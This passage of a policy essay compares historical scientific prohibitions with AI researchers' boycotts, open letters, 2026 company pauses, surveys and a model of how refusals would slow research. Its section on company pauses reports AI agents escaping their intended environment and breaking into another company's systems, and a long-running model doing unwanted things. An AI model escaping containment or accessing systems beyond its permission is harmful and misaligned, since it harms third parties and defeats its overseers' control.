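The criminal penalty came thirteen months later. On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. Chemistry World reports that the authorities also banned all three from reproductive medicine for life.

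The three were convicted of practicing medicine illegally, since none of them was qualified to work as a doctor. China's health ministry had banned editing embryos for reproduction in 2003, according to a CBS News report quoted in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. Yet a scientist reading the rules in 2017 would have had little reason to expect prison, and even after the verdict a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was still asking for better laws and heavier penalties.

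The case is therefore a poor way to compare the two deterrents. He Jiankui apparently foresaw neither the scale of the disgrace nor the sentence, so neither could deter him. Both may have deterred other people since. In a 2026 article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist described scientists who secretly favoured embryo editing but were too timid to speak up, no doubt with He Jiankui's fate in mind. It is impossible to say whether the disgrace or the prison term frightened them more.

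### Moratorium calls and private money

The organisers of the 2018 summit in Hong Kong declined to call for a ban on heritable gene editing. In March 2019, specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium (Genetic Literacy Project, *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). A third summit, in 2023, found that the evidence for safety was still missing and the public debate unfinished.

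On 27 May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on human germline editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). According to ISCT (2025), one of the three, they cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of patients who would benefit and the absence of ethical agreement. Their members mostly treat people who are already alive, and another scandal over edited babies could easily damage that business too. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force.

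It came just as investors were starting to fund embryo editing. Undark counted three American start-ups that had reportedly considered editing embryos for pregnancies. One of them, Preventive, raised $30 million, the largest known investment in the field, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, according to Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong back embryo editing startup Preventive*, a summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Preventive says it is doing preclinical research and has no plans to implant an embryo.

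A second company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, immediately started another, Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and under ethical oversight. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that by September the company was testing its technique on cells in New York. The three organisations had repeated their call in November 2025 because of such companies, in *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (ISCT, 2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made the case again in August.

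American law prevents some germline editing that disapproval alone could not. Since about 2016, Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its yearly spending bills that bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial involving edited embryos, so a clinic can't lawfully start a pregnancy with one. Benjamin Hurlbut credits the rider with holding off the practice while people debate it. But Congress must renew it every year, and Manhattan Genomics lobbied to change it. The Broad Institute also forbids germline use in its patent licences for several CRISPR tools.

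Neither barrier has much force abroad. Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of another biotechnology company, suggested that edited embryos might be implanted in a foreign country and thought a well-funded team could do it in 12 to 24 months. The scientific societies expect the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade.

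One of the conference's organisers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, told Undark that AI will probably destroy the world and that a more intelligent generation might have a better chance of preventing it. Someone who sees the forbidden work as a moral duty may care little about colleagues' disapproval and may not expect to feel guilty about doing it.

The technical objection to germline editing is getting weaker. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported in 2026 that it had edited human embryos without large deletions or chromosomal damage, although most of the embryos still showed mosaicism, according to Scientific American. Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped to organise all three summits, says that the technology isn't ready but is "getting there". The start-ups are trying to make the procedure safe, and once it is, a prohibition based mainly on safety will need another justification.

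### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses one form of each almost exclusively. The amino acids in natural proteins are left-handed, and the DNA helix twists to the right. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built entirely from such parts.

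Immune systems recognise microbes largely by shape. An antibody fits a bacterial protein roughly as a glove fits a hand, and it would not fit the mirror image. Immune cells also alert other cells by displaying fragments of invaders, but the enzymes that cut these fragments can't easily cut mirror proteins. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in people, livestock and crops with little to stop it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that viruses and the single-celled organisms that eat bacteria might not recognise it either. The bacterium would have trouble using most sugars, which would be the wrong way round, but it could live on nutrients that have no handedness.

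In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. They recommended that nobody try to create the bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless new evidence showed that the danger was not real. Some of them were giving up their own plans, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, describes how researchers around the world took up the subject after the warning.

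The European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. According to Ireland, no group is now known to be trying to build a mirror organism. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria, but this may refer to those older projects. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board considers mirror molecules low-risk and self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high-risk, according to the United Nations University. These assessments are not legally binding. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists are pushing for a ban or tight restrictions.

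Restraint required a real sacrifice from Adamala but little from the field as a whole. Experts think a mirror cell is 10 to 30 years away, so no company had a product to lose and no patient was waiting for one. Few laboratories had the skills to attempt to build one, and many of the people best placed to do so helped write the warning before anyone had built a career on a working organism. Researchers could also keep working on the parts of the field that looked profitable, such as mirror-image proteins, which last longer in the body and may make good drugs.

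That last concession could cause trouble later. The UN board notes that laboratories have already made enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, and that further progress would reduce the cost of assembling an organism. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, and success would solve much of the problem of building mirror cells too. The disagreement is now about which related research to restrict. At a 2026 meeting in Geneva, Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Swiss science-diplomacy foundation, argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of a framework that tries to anticipate every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Colleagues can enforce a narrow line more easily, but it permits more of the work that could lead to mirror bacteria.

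Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports on a possible way to detect mirror life, which might make a breach easier to spot. Detection would help if an organism escaped, but by then the warning against creating mirror life would have failed.

### The Soviet weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it at once and then enlarged its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat, together with military and agricultural institutes, employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

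Scientists promoted weapons work as well as following orders to do it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged the country's leaders to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after decades of political interference, and military money offered a way to rebuild it. He argued for this in the same years that Berg's committee asked biologists to postpone gene-splicing experiments for fear of an accident.

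Ken Alibek, a physician who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. In late 1991 he toured former American weapons sites, found them abandoned or converted, and soon afterwards left the programme. His account is self-serving in places, but it fits Bicchieri's view that people stop following a norm when they think others have stopped.

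The Soviet biological weapons program stayed secret for a long time. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the scale of the program. Only in 1992 did President Yeltsin admit that the military was responsible for the outbreak.

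Both the law and professional norms failed here. The convention had no inspectors and no penalties for individual scientists, so they faced almost no risk of formal punishment. Peer disapproval was also unlikely to deter them, because the only colleagues who knew about the work were doing it themselves, and the state rewarded them with housing, equipment and rank. Soviet scientists were less free to refuse than American professors, so the number who took part is weak evidence of how many approved.

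### Life scientists and dual-use work

Researchers have rarely surveyed ordinary life scientists about whether worries about misuse have changed their work. The best-known example is *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, which the US National Research Council published in 2009. The survey went to 10,000 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and fewer than 2,000 replied.

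About 15% of respondents, or 260 people, said they had changed their behaviour out of concern about dual-use research, though no rule required it. Some had dropped projects, while others had avoided certain collaborators or withheld results. Respondents generally preferred self-governance to mandatory controls.

The 15% figure could be far too high, because fewer than 20% of the scientists surveyed responded, and people who worry about misuse are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. If none of the scientists who didn't respond had changed their work, the share would fall to 2.6%. Even that would be a lot of abandoned or altered work across a whole profession, but the survey doesn't measure how much of it was dangerous. Some respondents may have dropped harmless projects or avoided foreign colleagues out of prejudice.

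Other evidence suggests that many scientists had never considered the question. The social scientist Brian Rappert and the biologist Malcolm Dando held seminars with life scientists in several countries during the 2000s and found that few of them knew much about the convention.

### When prohibitions held

The prohibition on mirror bacteria comes closest to success, though it is two years old and nobody has yet had much reason to break it. The norm against creating gene-edited children has worked best on people who need something from those who uphold it, such as publication in a journal, a university post or a CRISPR licence. It is much less effective against a founder who has private investors and a choice of countries. The prohibition on biological weapons failed completely to restrain Soviet weapons scientists, who needed nothing from foreign colleagues.

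Timing also mattered. Adamala and her co-authors objected when a mirror cell was at least a decade away, whereas Porteus objected to He Jiankui's work after the first embryo transfer. The people He Jiankui consulted could see what he wanted to do, but they objected privately, and there was no agreed procedure for getting a decision from someone with the power to stop him.

All of these judgements rest on a biased sample. Scientists who break a prohibition or publicly renounce a project may become famous, but someone who mentions an idea for a dangerous experiment to a friend and then drops it leaves no paper, grant or court case. Historians know about Robert Pollack's telephone call to Berg because a famous pause followed it. If such calls are common, professional norms prevent far more than the record suggests. But successful secret violations are also missing from the record. Biopreparat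 had tens of thousands of employees and stayed hidden from the public for more than fifteen years.

To show whether these prohibitions deter research, a survey would have to establish what scientists gave up, why, and whether somebody else did the work instead, rather than only count abandoned projects.

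## What AI researchers have refused, delayed and asked for

Nobody has run such a survey among AI researchers. The only evidence is the public record of boycotts, resignations, postponed releases and open letters, which people tend to group together as restraint although their effects differ a good deal. A researcher who refuses to do a piece of work gives something up, and the work may not happen. A company that delays a release has already done the work. Someone who signs a letter asking a government to act gives up very little, and nothing changes unless the government agrees.

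### History: refusals over military work

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre for military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. Two months later more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The president promised this almost immediately, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

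The boycott was a purely informal sanction, because the boycotters had no authority over KAIST and could only refuse to work with it. It is hard to say how much research the boycott prevented. The centre stayed open, and KAIST's president said that the university had never meant to build such weapons, in which case the promise did not change its plans.

Google employees won a larger concession that spring. Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would let the contract lapse in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025.

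The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, so the employees changed what Google did but probably not whether the military got its software. The contract was also tiny by Google's standards, and most of those who signed the letter did not work on it. By contrast, researchers at a frontier AI company who object to dangerous capability research are objecting to their employer's main business, and often to their own job.

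### History: delayed publication

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, and released larger and larger versions over the next nine months, a practice researchers call staged release.

The plan depended on other people's cooperation, a theme of Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field. An undergraduate who believed he had reproduced the model decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI and others. But in August two young researchers at Brown University released their own copy, trained with free computing power from Google. Persuading most people was not enough, just as it had not been in Szilard's first plan for secrecy about fission. OpenAI released the full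 model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, began to require authors to discuss the harm their work might do, but a year later it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Shevlane examines authors' incentive to avoid controversial topics in these statements. A conference can reject a paper, but by then the authors have already built the model and can post it online themselves. Shevlane concludes that reformers had "some minor successes" over this whole period and made slow progress against resistance from researchers and institutions.

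The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations on responsible publication. It suggested several ways to hold work back, such as waiting until safeguards are ready or until another group is close to publishing something similar. It foresaw, among other problems, that a competitor might use the delay to launch its own system and that a talented young researcher might prefer an employer with no review process because open publication is better for a career. The advice was voluntary and carried no penalty for researchers who ignored it.

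Leading companies began to keep their best models private. From 2020 OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through its own servers. The debate about safety may have contributed to this, but a company that withholds a model can also charge for access to it. The Partnership on AI had warned that a firm might present protecting its intellectual property as social responsibility, and it is difficult for outsiders to tell which motive is at work.

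All these measures concerned what researchers shared. None of them asked anyone to leave a model unbuilt.

### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The first well-known request of that kind came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

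No frontier company announced a pause in response to the letter. Elon Musk signed it and launched an AI company, xAI, in the same year. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing existing plans, and he criticised the letter. The letter drew public attention to the risks but seems to have had almost no effect on research.

In October 2025 the Institute organised a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition was to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and many politicians, clergy and celebrities, but not the heads of the leading AI companies.

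Like the 2015 summit's condition for editing human embryos, the statement does not specify who determines whether scientists agree. It is stricter in one respect, because it was aimed at development as well as use, but the companies continued development anyway.

### Pacing the Frontier

Nine months later, the companies' own employees wrote a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Attack Surface reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July, and 1,224 later.

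The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explain that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

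The letter's signatories want the means to slow down later if that becomes necessary. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. None of the signatories promised to refuse any work.

Signing was also easy because Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. An Anthropic employee who signed it was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, unlike the Google employees who contradicted theirs by protesting against Project Maven. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are in a position to do frontier research, so the signatories are a small minority, though an unusually senior one.

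The letter may matter more for what researchers learned from it about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race in which no actor is willing to stop alone. If people follow a norm only when they expect others to, a public list of worried colleagues is a reasonable first step towards one. But the list only shows that the signers want everyone to be able to slow down together, which doesn't mean they would think less of a colleague who carried on in the meantime.

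Company leaders had made similar requests before. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In September, OpenAI said it would work for common international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

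The companies were waiting for governments to act, but the US government was not keen. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the Treasury's response: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Company pauses in 2026

Two companies did stop some of their own work during 2026.

| Company | When | What stopped | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
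| OpenAI | By July | Internal access to one long-running model | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed |
| OpenAI | August, for two weeks | Parts of its model development | A model reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, among other concerns |
| Anthropic | November to January, at least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Time to improve security and alignment |

According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI stopped access to a model that a few staff had been using. The model had been trained to work on hard problems for long periods, and its persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. The company then used the failures to write new tests.

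In August, OpenAI paused aspects of development over safety for the first time, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. The safeguards include monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, according to TechSpot. OpenAI had also judged that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that committed it to pausing development at that risk level.

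OpenAI's pause is the clearest case of a written rule halting frontier work, but OpenAI wrote the rule, decided when it applied and faced no legal penalty for ignoring it. The company was already rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had started, so outsiders could hardly have checked it. TechSpot also raised the possibility that a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the company. Biologists and flu researchers likewise accepted limits while politicians or officials were interested in their work.

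Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its own most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The leaders of both companies had endorsed the same letter three weeks earlier, but the companies now disagreed in public about whether it was time to pause anything.

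Three months later Anthropic did hold back some work, although nothing had gone wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and it takes a great deal of computing power. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments. As a trial, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

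A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that Anthropic is also sacrificing some capabilities work by moving a significant number of researchers to alignment and safety. That could well matter more than the six-week pause.

### How much the delay achieves

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop, modelled Anthropic's delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

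Two or three days is only about 5–7% of six weeks. Some reduction is expected, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and the computers reserved for pretraining can do other useful work, so the company loses less than six weeks of progress. Its rivals lose no progress, so if one of them would have reached a dangerous capability first anyway, a delay at Anthropic does not change when that capability is reached.

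A rough calculation without a forecasting model gives a similar figure. Suppose the delay sets Anthropic back by two weeks of real progress, and Anthropic would otherwise have had a one-in-five chance of being first. The average postponement is then at most 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days. It would be smaller if a rival were close behind, because the rival would overtake Anthropic during those two weeks.

By the same reasoning, a six-week delay at every frontier company would achieve far more than the sum of separate delays, since no rival could fill the gap. The estimate measures what one company can do alone, and it supports the signatories' complaint about competition. It also omits some of the benefits Anthropic wanted from the extra time, such as better protection against the theft of its models, which would be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they would have without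 the delay.

Lifland thinks the delay is a step in the right direction but far from enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

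### Resignation and public condemnation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September was the most prominent refusal of 2026. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote in a post that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out, and the post had more than 24 million views within two days. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces it and describes how other researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI then gave warnings too.

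Senior figures backed Coxon. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Their support suggests that researchers can refuse this work without being treated as cranks. But agreeing with Coxon is much easier than following his example, and a company that loses one pretraining researcher can usually hire another.

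*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published in May 2026, suggests a conditional pledge. Researchers at frontier laboratories in America and China would promise to walk out together if enough of them signed up, which would spare people from resigning alone to no effect. The pledge remains a proposal.

Critics have also tried to sanction a company informally by shaming it. In Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 18 November, prominent figures condemned Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. Most open letters address the whole industry, so naming one company is fairly rare. Amodei announced the delay in pretraining twelve days later, but the delay had begun in November, and the timing alone doesn't show that the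 condemnation had any effect. An outside campaign group also has less influence over Anthropic's researchers than their own colleagues do.

### What AI researchers tell surveys

Surveys find considerable worry among AI researchers, but most of the people approached did not answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives response rates of 15% for the group's own 2023 survey and 4% for a larger one by a team at University College London (UCL), whose results Tech Brew (2025) summarised. The lead researcher on the first survey wrote the comparison, so it isn't neutral, but both rates are low. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) instead held in-depth interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities.

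| Study | Date | Who took part | Response rate | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI papers | 15% | Half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more |
| UCL | Summer 2024 | More than 4,200 AI researchers | 4% | About 40% opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% were in favour |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 leading researchers | Selected for interview | 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks |

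With a 4% response rate, the opinions of 24 out of every 25 people approached are unknown. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer than sceptics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

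The wording of the question makes a large difference. When the UCL team asked researchers in an open question what worried them most about AI, only 3% mentioned existential risk, and the share was the same in universities and industry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked and still spend more time worrying about disinformation. The unprompted answer is probably the better guide for a norm, because colleagues are unlikely to criticise each other over a danger they seldom think about.

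Both surveys predate most of the systems that alarmed people in 2026. In the UCL survey, 54% of researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse. Opinion on the speed of AI development seems to have shifted since these surveys. In the 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 38% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The three surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so they can't establish a trend, though recent events make one plausible.

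In the interviews, researchers at frontier companies took the prospect of explosive progress more seriously than academics did. So the people best placed to refuse the work are, on the whole, those who think it most consequential, and they are still doing it. Interviewees also disagreed about red lines, limits that nobody should cross. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that a survey of a larger group, American and Chinese experts, would also produce contradictory answers, with no clear majority on what the risks are or how to address them.

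No survey appears to have asked AI researchers what they think their colleagues believe, or whether they would lose respect by joining a project to automate AI research, though the answers would help show whether a norm exists. Dutch academics rated their own commitment to scientific norms far above their colleagues', and residents of Oklahoma City felt guilty about littering long before they expected others to look down on them for it. AI researchers could easily be privately uneasy too, while each assumes that the others are not.

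### A widely held worry

A professional norm against dangerous capability research would exist if researchers expected one another to avoid it and thought less of those who did not. There is little sign of such a norm among AI researchers. He Jiankui told only confidants about his gene-editing experiment before the twins were born. By contrast, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes that a start-up called Recursive says on its website that it is pioneering "safe, self-improving superintelligence". The company would probably not advertise this goal if it would disgrace the company among the people it hopes to hire.

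Many of the most worried researchers have a reason for carrying on that makes such a norm hard to establish. Amodei writes that when he was deciding whether to work in the field at all, he concluded that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. Anyone who believes this will see joining a careful company as the responsible thing to do, and will think better of a colleague who joins too. Disapproval has little effect on people who think they are reducing the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The belief is convenient for someone who runs an AI company, but that doesn't make it insincere.

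A weaker norm about how to do the work may be forming. By late 2026, staff as well as outsiders would probably have criticized a frontier company that carried on after its model had broken out of a test environment. Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become ordinary, and Anthropic delayed a training run without an accident forcing it to, three months after arguing that it had no need to pause. Perhaps each company now wants to look at least as careful as the other. But only two companies paused, a handful of times in all, and fear of regulation or of another embarrassing breach would explain those pauses about as well.

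Even that norm would let researchers do dangerous research, and would govern only its timing and security. The boycotters of 2018 made a simpler demand. They told one university not to build one kind of weapon and said what they would withhold if it did. AI researchers do not appear to have organised anything comparable against a company that is trying to automate AI research, and many of the researchers who might do so work for such companies.

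## Whether a consensus of researchers could slow frontier AI

If nearly every frontier researcher refused to do dangerous capability work, research might slow to about half its present pace, as long as people still did most of the research. But if only a third refused, hardly anyone outside the companies would notice. Refusal on either scale would require a professional norm against such work, which would be hard to establish at AI companies.

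### What a norm would need

Whether a consensus of researchers can restrain dangerous work depends mostly on four conditions. Researchers must agree on which work is off limits and be able to tell when somebody does it. Their disapproval must have consequences for that person, and there must be few people who could replace those who abstain. The case of mirror bacteria meets all four conditions fairly well, which helps explain why researchers have heeded the warning against creating them so far.

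The boundary is harder to draw in AI because the work changes by degrees. Building a mirror bacterium takes deliberate effort, but an engineer who writes a better tool for debugging training code helps automate AI research a little, and so does the colleague who uses it. A cruder boundary, such as refusing to train any model larger than today's largest, would be easier to apply but would permit dangerous work on smaller models.

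Breaches are also hard to detect. Physicists in 1940 could spot one in a journal. AI companies now keep private some research that they might once have shared, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, and people outside a company rarely learn who worked on what. Colleagues inside know, but many work on the same project and have little reason to disapprove of it.

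Researchers could enforce a norm against working for certain companies more easily than a norm against certain experiments, because employment is more visible than research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But the employment norm would also condemn the safety researchers who work at those companies.

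To deter researchers at AI companies, disapproval has to outweigh very high pay and the status they gain from capability results, which is much of the status they have. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Ana, the researcher in the earlier example, turned down the open project, but she would have joined if a raise had lifted its benefit from 35 to more than 43. Disapproval would hurt her more if her friends, her former supervisor and her likely future employers all shared it, which would take a broad consensus.

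### How much a refusal would slow research

The effect of a refusal depends on how many researchers abstain and how many of them their employers can replace. Suppose that a fraction *f* abstains and that companies replace a share *r* of them with people who are just as good. Human research labour then falls to this fraction of its earlier level:

**1 − f(1 − r)**

If 30% of researchers abstain and companies replace 70% of them, the field loses 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of its labour and keeps 91%. If 90% abstain and companies can replace only 20% of them, the field keeps 28%.

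Progress would probably fall proportionally less than labour, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time keeping up with it. A simple assumption is that speed varies with the square root of labour. With 28% of its labour, the field would move at √0.28, or about 53%, of its old speed, and 12 months of progress would take 12 ÷ √0.28, or about 22.7 months.

The refusal would not reduce the labour supplied by AI systems. If they supply half of all research labour, the total falls only to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 64%. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so 12 months of progress would take 15 months. The table also shows the results for a larger exponent, 3/4, which makes the number of researchers matter more.

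| Scenario | Labour remaining | Months needed, square root | Months needed, exponent 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% abstain, 70% of them replaced | 91% | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| 90% abstain, 20% of them replaced | 28% | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| 90% abstain, 20% replaced, AI supplies half the labour | 64% | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| 90% abstain, 20% replaced, AI supplies nine-tenths | 93% | 12.5 | 12.7 |

A refusal to work on frontier AI would cause a long delay only if many researchers joined it and companies could not replace most of them. Suppose research speed scales with the square root of the number of researchers, and a project would otherwise take a year. If 90% of researchers refuse but companies can replace 70% of those who do, the project takes only two months longer. If 30% refuse and companies can replace only 20% of them, the delay is slightly less than two months.

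These figures are illustrative, and some of their assumptions are shaky. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical support for the square root. In its model, each researcher either innovates, which advances their own knowledge by one step, or copies someone who knows more. If everyone can see who is ahead, the field's speed grows with the square root of its size. A bigger field advances faster, so its members spend more of their time catching up. If nobody can see who knows what, speed approaches a ceiling however many people join, and losing some of them would matter even less.

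Secretive companies may be closer to that second situation than an open academic field is. But the model is abstract, and nobody has fitted it to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the 3/4 exponent for research in the economy as a whole and acknowledges that the true figure is hard to estimate.

The labour formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, although some produce much more than others. Nunn and colleagues cite Price's law, the observation that the square root of the number of contributors to a field produce half of its output. In a field of 10,000 people, that would be 100. If frontier AI is similar, a refusal by a few hundred of the most productive researchers could slow it more than a refusal by several thousand others. Most of the field could also leave without much effect if the most productive people stayed.

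### How scarce researchers are

The bidding for top researchers suggests that companies find them hard to replace, but high offers can also reflect the value of being first. A company might pay $100 million for someone who puts it a few weeks ahead of a rival, even if the next-best candidate would eventually have the same ideas.

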